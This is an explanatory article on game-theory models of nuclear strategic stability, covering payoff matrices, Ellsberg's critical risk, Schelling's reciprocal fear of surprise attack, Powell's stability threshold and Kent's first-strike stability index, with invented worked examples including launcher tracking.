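# Game-theory models of strategic stability in nuclear and AI arms competition

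## Strategic stability and how a game matrix represents it

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race each other in arms. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building bombers and missiles that could destroy an opponent's forces, and much of its society, within hours. Strategists have often expressed the idea with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since about 2016, some have applied the same games to competition in advanced AI. The basic tool is a table with two rows and two columns, and much of the disagreement in the field is about which numbers belong in it.

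### What the term covers

Governments use the phrase "strategic stability" loosely. Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator, distinguished three senses, which the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton reports in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In the narrowest sense, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a regional or global order in which states live in harmony. The game models concern the narrowest sense.

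Strategic stability in this sense combines crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, with arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to add weapons because the rival might. Acton thinks these are really one problem, since the same fear, that the other side might use its weapons first in a crisis, produces different reactions depending on how much time a government has. Within minutes or days it can launch. Within hours or days it can raise its alert level, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move existing weapons, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. Over years it can build more weapons.

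Acton's definition of crisis stability counts only first use that comes from fear of the other side's first use. A war launched to gain territory is therefore not evidence of instability in this sense. Acton uses "first-strike stability" for the part of crisis stability that depends on silos, missile accuracy and interceptors. He treats it as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because bad advice, panic and misread signals also push leaders toward war.

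In this literature, a first strike usually means a counterforce attack, which targets the rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities or industry. Its purpose is to destroy weapons before the rival can launch them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing such an attack, and counting weapons does not measure it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter discussed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy who had ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the bombers were in very strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it.

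Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy the target. Clearing the third hurdle depends on what militaries now call nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders. If the orders don't arrive, a country can't launch a second strike even if its missiles survive.

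### Reading the matrix

A simple game matrix has two players, here governments called Row and Column. Each chooses either restraint or defection, the standard word for the uncooperative move, without knowing the other's choice. Each of the four possible outcomes has a cell in the matrix, which lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome.

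| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column restrains | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A reader can find Row's best reply by holding Column's choice fixed and comparing Row's two numbers. If Column restrains, Row gets 3 from restraint and 5 from defection. If Column defects, Row gets 0 from restraint and 1 from defection. Defection is therefore Row's dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best reply to whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so defection is dominant for Column too, and both end in the bottom right cell with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. That cell is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

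The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual letters for the four payoffs. T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a player who restrains, R the reward for joint restraint, P the punishment for joint defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for restraining alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument for defection uses only that order, so changing the 5 to 500 would not affect it, and it does not require comparing Row's satisfaction with Column's.

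### Three games, one payoff apart

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so reassurance is useless. This is a strong claim to make about a nuclear rivalry. If defecting means launching an attack, war follows almost automatically, and the historian Benjamin Wilson points out in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) that nobody who believed deterrence could be made stable can have thought they were in that game. The claim is easier to accept if defecting means building more missiles.

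Now lower P, the payoff when both defect, from 1 to −10 and leave everything else alone.

| Chicken | Column restrains | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Defection is still the best reply to restraint, but the best reply to defection is now restraint, since 0 beats −10. Neither player therefore has a dominant strategy. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each, one side stands firm while the other backs down. The name Chicken comes from a contest in which two drivers race toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Applying the game to a nuclear crisis assumes that a clash is worse for each side than a humiliating retreat, so each gains by convincing the other that it will not retreat. In this setting, a side can use brinkmanship, which is coercion by raising the shared risk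 of a war that neither side would choose.

Go back to the first table and lower T instead, from 5 to 2.

| Stag hunt | Column restrains | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side's best reply is now to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria. In Rousseau's story, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a smaller animal alone. Jervis opens *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with this story to show how states that are all content with the status quo can still end up worse off because no authority can enforce a bargain between them. Neither player in this game wants to exploit the other. They defect because they doubt each other, so inspections and other kinds of reassurance can change the result.

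In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have reason to defect both to exploit the other side (T > R) and to avoid being exploited (P > S). Only the first reason is present in Chicken and only the second in the stag hunt, so *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) ranks both as weaker dilemmas than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Second-strike capability can produce this change in T. Suppose that defecting means a nuclear attack. If Column's missiles can survive it and fire back, Row's payoff from attacking a peaceful Column drops below its payoff from peace, and a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Row's temptation therefore depends on how well Column protects its forces. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to spread the idea of stability, drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a "good" weapon can hurt only people, while a "bad" one can destroy the other side's striking force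 and so rewards going first. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, took the same view when he told the Senate that he was pleased the Soviets were developing retaliatory forces that could survive an attack. When some senators asked why he would not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that an enemy who feared for its weapons was the one that might attack.

If both sides' forces were perfectly protected, striking first would gain nothing. T, P and S would all be about equally low, and waiting would be at least as good as attacking, even against a rival who was about to launch. Real forces are only partly protected, so a first strike destroys some of them, S stays a little below P, and mutual attack remains an equilibrium that frightened governments could reach.

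Whether "the nuclear rivalry" is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken therefore depends on which decision is being modelled. Buying missiles, refusing to yield over Berlin and launching on a radar report are different choices with different payoffs, and one pair of governments can face all of them in a single year. There are also many more two-by-two games than the three famous ones. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, uses a catalogue that sorts them by payoff order into 144 classes. Of these, 108 have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, 18 have two and 18 have none. Most of the classes are asymmetric, as a rivalry between a state with a large arsenal and a state with a small one presumably is.

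### When the order of the payoffs is not enough

The order of the payoffs is enough to show that the stag hunt has two equilibria. Working out how much a government must trust its rival before restraint becomes the better choice also requires the sizes of the payoffs.

Row estimates that Column will restrain with probability q. With the payoffs above, restraint is worth 3q to Row on average and defection is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so restraint is better whenever q is above 0.5. If S, the payoff for restraining alone, falls from 0 to −8, the order of the payoffs and the two equilibria stay the same. But restraint is now worth 3q − 8(1 − q), or 11q − 8, which exceeds 1 + q only when q is above 0.9. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of defection should therefore restrain in the first case and defect in the second. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a paper on repeated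 games, uses different stag-hunt payoffs (10 for joint restraint, 0 for restraining alone, 8 for defecting whatever the other player does), which put the break-even point at 0.8.

Averages like these need cardinal utilities, numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Economists had largely dropped such numbers by the 1940s. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) recounts how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought them back for choice under uncertainty, by giving each outcome a utility and averaging the utilities weighted by probability. In principle, an observer can work out a leader's utilities from the gambles the leader would accept. For example, if the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0, and a leader is indifferent between a tense peace and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the best outcome and a 10 percent chance of the worst, the tense peace scores 0.9.

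Nobody can run that procedure on a cabinet deciding about nuclear war, so the modeler usually picks the payoff numbers. Conclusions that depend only on the order of the payoffs are therefore more reliable than those that depend on a specific threshold, but most claims about crisis stability require a threshold.

### Where the approach came from

Much of this developed around the RAND Corporation, a California research organization funded by the US Air Force. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the Prisoner's Dilemma there in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

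Wohlstetter's group at RAND studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Its 1956 report recommended shelters, dispersal and, above all, getting the planes airborne within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was placing up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. This made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground, but planes that take off on ambiguous evidence will also take off on false alarms. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained in April 1958 that two fleets launched in error might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun.

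Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) asks whether two sides that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war. According to Wilson's reconstruction, Schelling first tried a two-by-two game, was disappointed with it, and turned to equations in which each side keeps adjusting its probability of attacking by mistake. An equilibrium of such a system is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. Schelling knew this technique from the Keynesian models of national income he built in the 1940s.

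Wohlstetter had recommended protected forces for years without calling them stabilizing. Wilson found the draft from September 1958, some months after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND, in which Wohlstetter penciled in that "a stable equilibrium" takes ingenuity to devise. By December Schelling had borrowed from Wohlstetter in turn, writing that the balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first, and the ideas of stability and protected forces have been hard to separate since.

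Schelling's own foreword to Colby and Gerson instead gives Wohlstetter's paper the decisive role and traces the word "stable" to elementary physics. In the same volume, Michael Gerson writes that the idea developed slowly and that no one person deserves the credit. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who compared mutual vulnerability to a gunfighters' duel as early as 1954. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Brodie's passage shows that the argument about incentives is older than 1958, while the dated drafts are good evidence that the concept of a stable equilibrium reached nuclear strategy through Schelling.

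Wilson's sharper charge is that strategists attached the new word to policies they had already chosen. *Strange Stability* (2025) extends this charge to the whole circle of scientists who advised Washington on arms control. In a Harvard Gazette interview about the book, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson says they applied stability arguments flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, and ties this to the weapons contractors and other institutions they represented. In another example, from Gerson's history, the US Navy worked out much of the logic of crisis stability in the late 1950s, while it was competing with the Air Force for money and had missile submarines to offer. The Navy argued that vulnerable forces create pressure to fire early. Its reasoning was sound whatever its motive, but when someone calls a weapon stabilizing, it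 is fair to ask which payoff it changes and by how much.

Game theory played a smaller part in these beginnings than many people assume. Schelling denied for decades that strategic thought depended on it. Wilson dates the Chicken matrix to the mid-1960s, several years after Schelling set out the theory of risky threats that people now explain with it. Some of the best-known matrices restate arguments that strategists first made in words or with other mathematics.

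Three questions about the games remain: what follows from them once analysts put in actual forces, warning times and beliefs; what they predict when machines take over part of warning, deciding and launching; and how far anyone should trust the answers, given that no two nuclear powers have ever fought the war the payoffs describe.

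## The decision to wait or strike

A government that fears a nuclear attack can wait or strike first, and the more likely the attack seems, the better striking first looks. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg worked out how likely an attack must seem before striking first becomes the better choice. He reduced the problem to a small table and one fraction, and most later work on crisis stability uses some version of that fraction.

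### Ellsberg's matrix

| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | u11, v11 | u12, v21 |
| **United States strikes** | u21, v12 | no separate entry |

The u's are American payoffs and the v's are Soviet ones. For both countries, the subscript 11 stands for no all-out war, 21 for striking first and 12 for absorbing the other side's first strike. p is the American estimate of the chance that the Soviets will strike during some period, and q is the Soviet estimate of the chance that the Americans will. There is no separate payoff for both sides striking, so a side that strikes gets its strike-first payoff whatever the other side was about to do.

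Ellsberg described the choice to wait or strike as two simultaneous decision problems, one in Washington and one in Moscow, that share some elements. He declined to define it as a game, although it looks like one. To solve a game, an analyst has to derive each player's choice from the other's. Ellsberg instead gave each side a belief about the other, and he treated the Soviet payoffs as American estimates that could be wrong. "Wait" is also less specific than a move in a game, because it covers anything a government would do instead of launching an all-out attack.

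Take the Soviet problem. If Moscow waits, it gets v11 with probability 1 − q and v12 with probability q. If it strikes, it gets v21. So it should wait as long as

(1 − q)·v11 + q·v12 > v21

Moving the terms around gives v11 − v21 > q·(v11 − v12). Peace is better than absorbing an attack, so v11 − v12 is positive and both sides can be divided by it. Waiting is better whenever q is below

q* = (v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

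Ellsberg called q* the critical risk. A side prefers to strike first if the probability of being attacked is above q*. In the fraction for q*, the numerator is what Moscow would lose by starting a war that was not otherwise coming, and the denominator is what it would lose by waiting and being attacked.

In an invented example, peace is worth 0 to Moscow, absorbing a first strike is worth −100, and striking first is worth −80 because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. The critical risk is then 80/100, or 0.8, so Moscow should wait unless it is more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. If the American forces became easy to destroy, a Soviet first strike would leave little to retaliate with, so the value of striking first would rise to −20 and the critical risk would drop to 0.2. If the Americans instead put their missiles on submarines that nobody could find, the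 value of striking first would fall to −98 and the critical risk would rise to 0.98.

| American forces | v21 | Critical risk | Advantage of waiting when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly protected | −80 | 0.80 | 70 |
| Easy to destroy | −20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Secure at sea | −98 | 0.98 | 88 |

The last column shows Ellsberg's other measure of how reliable deterrence is, the value of waiting minus the value of striking. He wanted this gap to be wide, not just positive, because American estimates of Soviet payoffs might be badly wrong, the payoffs might shift, and somebody in Moscow might act on impulse or without authority. He also expected Soviet leaders to take more care to prevent accidents and false alarms when striking looked much worse than waiting.

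Ellsberg's fraction matters only if striking first makes a real difference to how much of a country survives. Wohlstetter reported that perhaps the prevalent belief at the time, held by Winston Churchill among others, was that the two powers were like two scorpions in a bottle and that a general war could only end in mutual extinction. If that is right, v21 equals v12 and the critical risk is 1, so no amount of fear justifies striking first.

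### When peace gets worse

The critical risk can fall without any change in weapons. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war, allies drifting away and uprisings at home as things that would lower v11, the Soviet payoff from continued peace. If v11 in the first row of the table drops from 0 to −40 because Moscow is losing a conventional war, the critical risk falls from 0.8 to 40/60, or about 0.67, which is worse but not disastrous. With the vulnerable American forces of the second row, the same drop makes waiting worth at best −40, while striking first is worth −20. Moscow would then prefer to strike even if it were certain that the Americans never would. Ellsberg pointed out that deterrence requires v11 > v21, and that nuclear weapons on both sides do not guarantee this.

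A conventional war between nuclear powers seems especially dangerous when forces are vulnerable, but governments can see that. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models a first-strike incentive that depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. In this model, nuclear instability makes conventional war much less likely. If that is right, a high critical risk has a drawback, since it makes smaller wars safer to start. Ellsberg's table can't show this because it takes the peacetime payoff as given.

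### Exposed missiles in Europe

Ellsberg's general advice was to protect American forces without making them much better at striking first, for example with missile submarines, airborne bombers, hardened silos and mobile land-based missiles. These all lower v21, the Soviet payoff from striking first, and leave v12 roughly unchanged. In a footnote he considered pushing v21 below v12. Moscow would have to believe that a Soviet first strike would bring annihilation, while a war that began any other way would bring an American attack on military targets only. The critical risk would then be above 1, and Moscow would do better to wait even if an American attack were certain.

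The one case he worked through had the opposite result. Suppose Washington wants to strengthen deterrence and considers only how to lower v21. It places intermediate-range missiles in Europe because more missiles mean more retaliation. The missiles are in fixed, unprotected positions and take a long time to fire.

These missiles would do little to lower v21, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them before launch. But they would greatly strengthen an American first strike, so v12 would fall sharply. If v21 goes from −80 to −82 and v12 from −100 to −160, again using invented numbers, the Soviet critical risk drops from 0.8 to about 0.51. Deterrence has improved slightly by the one measure Washington was looking at, but Moscow would now strike on much weaker evidence of an American attack.

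The new missiles also lower the American critical risk, which makes the situation less stable. They raise u21, the American payoff from striking first, but hardly change u12, the payoff from being struck first, because they would not survive a Soviet attack. If u21 rises from −80 to −50 and u12 stays at −100, the American critical risk falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Soviet planners can make the same calculation, so they have reason to raise q, their estimate of the chance of an American strike, just when their own critical risk has fallen.

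Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, offered a case for the missiles, or at least for a better American first strike. He argued that a high u21 would deter the Soviets from serious provocations short of nuclear attack, because they would worry that the United States might strike first. Ellsberg had objections to the policy that he did not set out in the paper. He did note that Kahn's aim conflicts with the aim of deterring a Soviet first strike, and he thought the table was mainly useful for revealing such conflicts. He called it "a machine for asking useful questions" and said it was in no sense one for providing answers.

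### Tracking mobile launchers

A land-mobile missile is safe mainly because the enemy does not know where it is. Suppose one country, the tracker, gets software that combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals well enough to follow most of its rival's launchers most of the time. The software would undo one of the measures on Ellsberg's list, and we can use the same steps to work out how it would affect each side.

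When a state can track its rival's missile launchers, its payoff from striking first rises because fewer launchers would survive to retaliate. Its payoff from absorbing a first strike barely changes, since tracking empty launchers is of little use, though it may improve a bit if the rival holds some missiles back and the state can find them. The rival's payoff from absorbing a first strike falls, because it would lose the weapons it was counting on to retaliate, and with them most of its bargaining power over how the war ends. Its payoff from striking first stays about the same, because missiles it has already launched can't be destroyed on the ground.

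| | Striking first | Absorbing a first strike | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, before | −80 | −100 | 0.80 |
| Tracker, after | −40 | −100 | 0.40 |
| Launcher owner, before | −80 | −100 | 0.80 |
| Launcher owner, after | −80 | −130 | 0.62 |

So both thresholds fall, and the tracker's falls further with these numbers. If both countries could track each other's launchers, each would have payoffs of −40 for striking first and −130 for being struck first, and a critical risk of about 0.31. The numbers are made up, so only the directions matter. How far the payoffs move depends on how many launchers would survive, which has to be calculated from force numbers. Tracking is in one way worse than the missiles in Europe, because those made a first strike slightly worse for the Soviet Union, while tracking does nothing to make the rival's first strike less attractive.

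Each government's critical risk depends on what it believes. The owner can't test the tracker's software, so rumors that it works could lower the owner's critical risk even if the software fails whenever the launchers leave their garrisons. If the software works and the tracker keeps it secret, only the tracker's critical risk falls. If the owner learned of the program, it would probably respond whether or not the software worked. Decoys or submarines would bring the tracker's critical risk back up. So would a policy of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the weapons arrive. Under that policy, however, a sensor error can start a war.

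### Reciprocal fear

Ellsberg treated q, the Soviet estimate of the chance of an American strike, as given, but it depends partly on what Moscow thinks Washington fears, which depends on what Washington thinks Moscow fears. The 1958 paper on this problem, which Schelling (1980) reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner thinks the burglar is about to, and so on. A temptation too small to make either of them shoot might grow as each takes the other's fear into account, perhaps even if both calculate correctly.

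In the two-by-two game that Schelling tried first, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or a loss of control. If this probability is 0.2 for both sides, each can expect 0.64 when both choose to hold back. A side that chooses to attack while the other chooses to hold back can expect only 0.4, so both hold back. If the probability is 0.8 for both, a side whose opponent chooses to hold back can expect 0.04 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking. Both sides then attack, because the game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma.

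Striking becomes the better choice when the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5. With the same payoffs, Ellsberg's formula gives a threshold of one third, because it counts the full first-strike payoff of 0.5 even when both sides attack at once. In a footnote, Schelling gave a rule that uses all four payoffs. A side should hold back if the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack is smaller than the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly waiting. This reduces to Ellsberg's rule when striking first and striking simultaneously have the same payoff.

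Schelling found that this game does not produce the spiral. If both probabilities are below the limit, it makes no difference whether they are 0.05 or 0.45, because each side can see that the other has no reason to strike and so has nothing further to fear. If either is above the limit, both sides attack at once. The result was the same when the players moved in turn, with each turn standing for one more round of "he thinks I think."

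Oddly, the game implies that a country facing an unreliable opponent can gain by visibly weakening its own first strike, or by paying for the opponent's alarm system. Suppose that side C has a 0.6 chance of attacking by mistake and side R has a 0.2 chance. R does better by attacking, and C knows this and attacks too, so both get a payoff of 0. If R cannot achieve surprise even when it tries, it no longer gains from going first. Both sides then hold back, and R's expected payoff is 0.08.

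### When fear converges and when it runs away

Schelling's second model does produce a spiral, because in it fear changes the likelihood of an attack without anyone deciding to attack, as with a nervous homeowner or a committee whose vote depends on who turns up that day. The version that mattered for nuclear strategy was the warning system. A system sensitive enough to catch every bomber will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it is rational for it to launch on weaker evidence. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war by accident. Its rival notices that it now faces a higher chance of attack, and so has the same reason to accept weaker evidence.

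A side's response is the number of percentage points its chance of a mistaken attack rises when the other side's chance rises by one point. If both responses are 0.5, an initial one-point rise on the first side raises the other side's chance by 0.5 points, which raises the first side's by another 0.25. The increases keep shrinking, and the first side's chance ends up about 1.33 points higher than it started. In general, the increases die out if the product of the two responses is less than 1, and the first side's total rise equals its initial rise divided by (1 minus that product).

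Because only the product of the two sides' responses matters, one jumpy government does not have to cause a runaway. Suppose one side raises its chance of striking by 2 percentage points for every point the other side's chance rises, and the other side responds to each point with 0.4 points. The product is 0.8, so an initial rise grows fivefold and then stops. If the calmer side's response increases to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and each round of increases is larger than the last. The responses can change as the probabilities rise, so even then the probabilities may still settle at a higher level.

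A stable outcome in this model can still be dangerous. Wilson solved the equations for a simple kind of warning system and found two points at which neither side wanted to change its settings. The self-correcting point had the higher chances of mistaken attack. Even there, both sides would be better off if both relaxed. Schelling showed that if the two sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning systems. Such a bargain is hard to enforce because it depends on how much evidence a government will demand in a future emergency, which no inspector can see. Schelling also warned that some improvements in warning technology can backfire by leading each side to choose a setting with more false alarms.

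This model assumes that each side reacts to the other's current setting as though it will not change, though it always does. Schelling also considered the case where each side chooses its setting once, knowing the other's options but not its choice, which could lead to the same resting point. The runaway happens only if governments keep reacting and never look ahead. That may be a fair description of two military bureaucracies raising their alert levels overnight, but it is less convincing for leaders who have weeks to think and can telephone each other.

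Ellsberg suggested in a footnote that reciprocal fear matters most when both critical risks are low. If both were 0.2, a small shock could be enough to make a side strike, whereas at 0.98 each side would still want to wait even if both were quite nervous.

### Powell's objection

The usual argument about crisis stability is that even though a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation, striking may still look like the lesser evil if going first helps and war seems likely enough. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Powell (1989) studied games in which striking first gives an advantage but nobody ever strikes. Powell concluded that strategists pay too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable. This is close to what Schelling found in the first game, where fears about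 the other side's fears cannot build up unless someone has a reason to strike in the first place.

*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009), a book chapter first printed in 1990, describes a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear war is zero despite significant first-strike advantages. One assumption is that there are only two nuclear superpowers, which Powell then relaxes. With M superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if each would strike first only when it thought the chance of war exceeded a threshold that is above (M − 1)/M. This fraction is one half for two powers, two thirds for three, and about 0.89 for nine.

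Adding up probabilities shows roughly where such a fraction comes from. Suppose two governments will each strike only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to strike first. They cannot both be willing to strike, because their chances of going first would add up to more than 100 percent. If only one of them might strike, it has no attack to fear and so no reason to strike. The same contradiction arises with three governments if the threshold is above two thirds.

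Powell's threshold serves the same purpose as Ellsberg's critical risk, so the invented cases can be compared with it. A critical risk of 0.8 on both sides is well above the threshold of one half, while vulnerable forces, at 0.2, and the tracker, at 0.4, are below it. Powell's conditions are sufficient for stability but may not be necessary, so these two cases won't necessarily lead to war, but his result no longer assures stability. Even 0.8 would be too low if all nine of today's nuclear-armed states were drawn into one crisis.

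The counting argument relies on two further conditions that automation could plausibly remove. The first is that every strike is somebody's choice. An automated launch system, which can release nuclear weapons without a further human decision once it is switched on, adds a chance of attack through sensor or software errors, and a government's reluctance to go to war does not reduce that chance. It plays the same role as the probability of a mistaken attack in Schelling's first game. Even a badly built system would not normally frighten a rival into striking first if the critical risk is 0.8, but it might during an alert if the critical risk is 0.2. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, similarly argues that when both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither can credibly threaten a deliberate all-out strike, and the risk in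 a crisis is that events get out of control.

The argument also assumes that the two governments' estimates are consistent. The chances of each side going first can't add up to more than 100 percent, but that limit applies only if both sides use the same estimates. If Washington thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Moscow will go first, and Moscow thinks the same of Washington, both estimates are above one half and both governments may want to strike, even though they can't both be right. Governments can usually learn something about each other's intentions from speeches, troop movements and diplomats. They would learn much less about how the other side's secret software will read an ambiguous radar track, so each would have to guess.

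## From weapons counts to payoffs

Analysts usually get the payoffs in Ellsberg's matrix from an exchange model. The model starts with two countries' weapons, calculates what would survive a first strike by either one, and converts the damage on each side into a cost. Most of this is arithmetic, but converting damage into a cost requires judgment about what a government values.

### What survives a first strike

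Suppose two countries each have 400 missiles in silos, with three warheads on each missile, and ten submarines at sea, with 70 warheads on each submarine. That makes 1,900 warheads per country. One country attacks, aiming one warhead at each of the other's silos, and each warhead has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target. About 100 silo missiles survive, carrying 300 warheads. The attacker can't find the submarines, so the victim can retaliate with 1,000 warheads, including the 700 at sea. The attacker still has 1,500 warheads for other targets.

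Alert rates affect the result as much as the number of weapons does. If five of the submarines are in port when the attack comes, a handful of warheads can destroy them, and retaliation drops to 650 warheads. The number of warheads per missile matters too. With three on each missile, one attacking warhead destroys 2.25 warheads on average. If the 1,200 silo warheads were on single-warhead missiles, the attacker would need 1,200 warheads to destroy 900.

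In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a Los Alamos paper, Canavan (2001) gives the general rule for silo survival. If the attacker sends an average of r warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying it, a silo survives with probability 1 − rp when r is below 1, and (1 − p)^r when r is above 1. Canavan then uses the model to look for the division of warheads between silos and other targets that is least bad for the attacker.

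### Converting damage into a cost

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, developed the best-known conversion at RAND in the 1980s. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), describes a nagging worry about the standard test of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would lose by striking first with what it would lose by remaining at peace. Like Ellsberg, Kent also wanted to account for each side's fear of being struck first.

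Kent and David Thaler defined a side's cost in a nuclear war as

cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the rival)

Damage here is the share of a country's "value" that the other side destroys. If each side loses 70 percent, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The second term is a penalty for damage a side fails to inflict, and Kent chose the weight of 0.3 because a government presumably cares more about protecting itself than about hurting its rival. The first-strike stability index is then

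index = (C1/C2 for one side) × (C1/C2 for the other)

where C1 is a side's cost if it strikes first and C2 is its cost if it strikes second. If neither side can reduce its losses by going first, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side could strike first at no cost, the index would be 0. When peace costs nothing, each ratio is also Ellsberg's critical risk.

Kent and Thaler read the damage off curves. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, used exponential functions instead, which give

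C1 = (1 − e^(−kS′) + L·e^(−k′F)) / (1 + L)

C2 = (1 − e^(−kF′) + L·e^(−k′S)) / (1 + L)

F is the number of warheads a side lands on its rival's valued targets when it strikes first, and S is the number it lands when it retaliates. k is 1 divided by the number of valued targets the side has. F′, S′ and k′ are the same quantities for the rival. L is the weight on damage not inflicted, and e is about 2.718. Dividing by 1 + L keeps the cost between 0 and 1. The term 1 − e^(−kS′) is the share of its targets' total value that a first striker loses to retaliation. This share rises quickly as S′ grows and then levels off, because each side aims at the most valuable targets first. With 1,000 targets, the first 1,000 warheads destroy 63 percent of the value and the next 1,000 destroy another 23 percent.

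In the invented case, F is 1,500 and S is 1,000 for both countries. With k = 1/1000 and L = 0.3,

C1 = (1 − e^(−1) + 0.3·e^(−1.5)) / 1.3 = (0.632 + 0.067) / 1.3 = 0.54

C2 = (1 − e^(−1.5) + 0.3·e^(−1)) / 1.3 = (0.777 + 0.110) / 1.3 = 0.68

Each ratio is about 0.79, and the index is about 0.62. An attacker trying to minimize its cost would actually send about two warheads at each silo, leaving itself 1,100 warheads for other targets and the victim 775 for retaliation. The index would then rise only slightly, to 0.63.

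Now suppose both countries learn to track submarines and can sink them with torpedoes at the start of a war.

| Submarines that survive | Warheads in retaliation | C1 | C2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Five | 650 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| None | 300 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Most of the fall comes from C1, because going second was already terrible and tracking makes going first much less so. If only one country can track submarines and it can sink all ten, the index is 0.26. The index doesn't show how much the two countries differ, with a ratio of 0.37 for the tracker and 0.70 for its rival.

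Kent normally used the index only to compare one set of forces with another. None of these scores is a probability of war. An index of 0.62 does not mean a 38 percent chance of an attack, because the formula leaves out how often crises happen and how likely each government thinks an attack is.

### The late Cold War balance

The RAND studies found the superpower balance more stable than many people feared. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They also concluded that cutting weapons would do little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more than the totals. For example, a treaty that halved the submarine fleets without raising the share at sea, or one that banned mobile land-based missiles, would remove many of the warheads that could survive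 an attack.

Kent recalls the group finding that some cheating on arms control agreements could make a first strike less attractive, because a country can't target missiles it can't find, even if it knows they exist. The group decided not to emphasize this finding.

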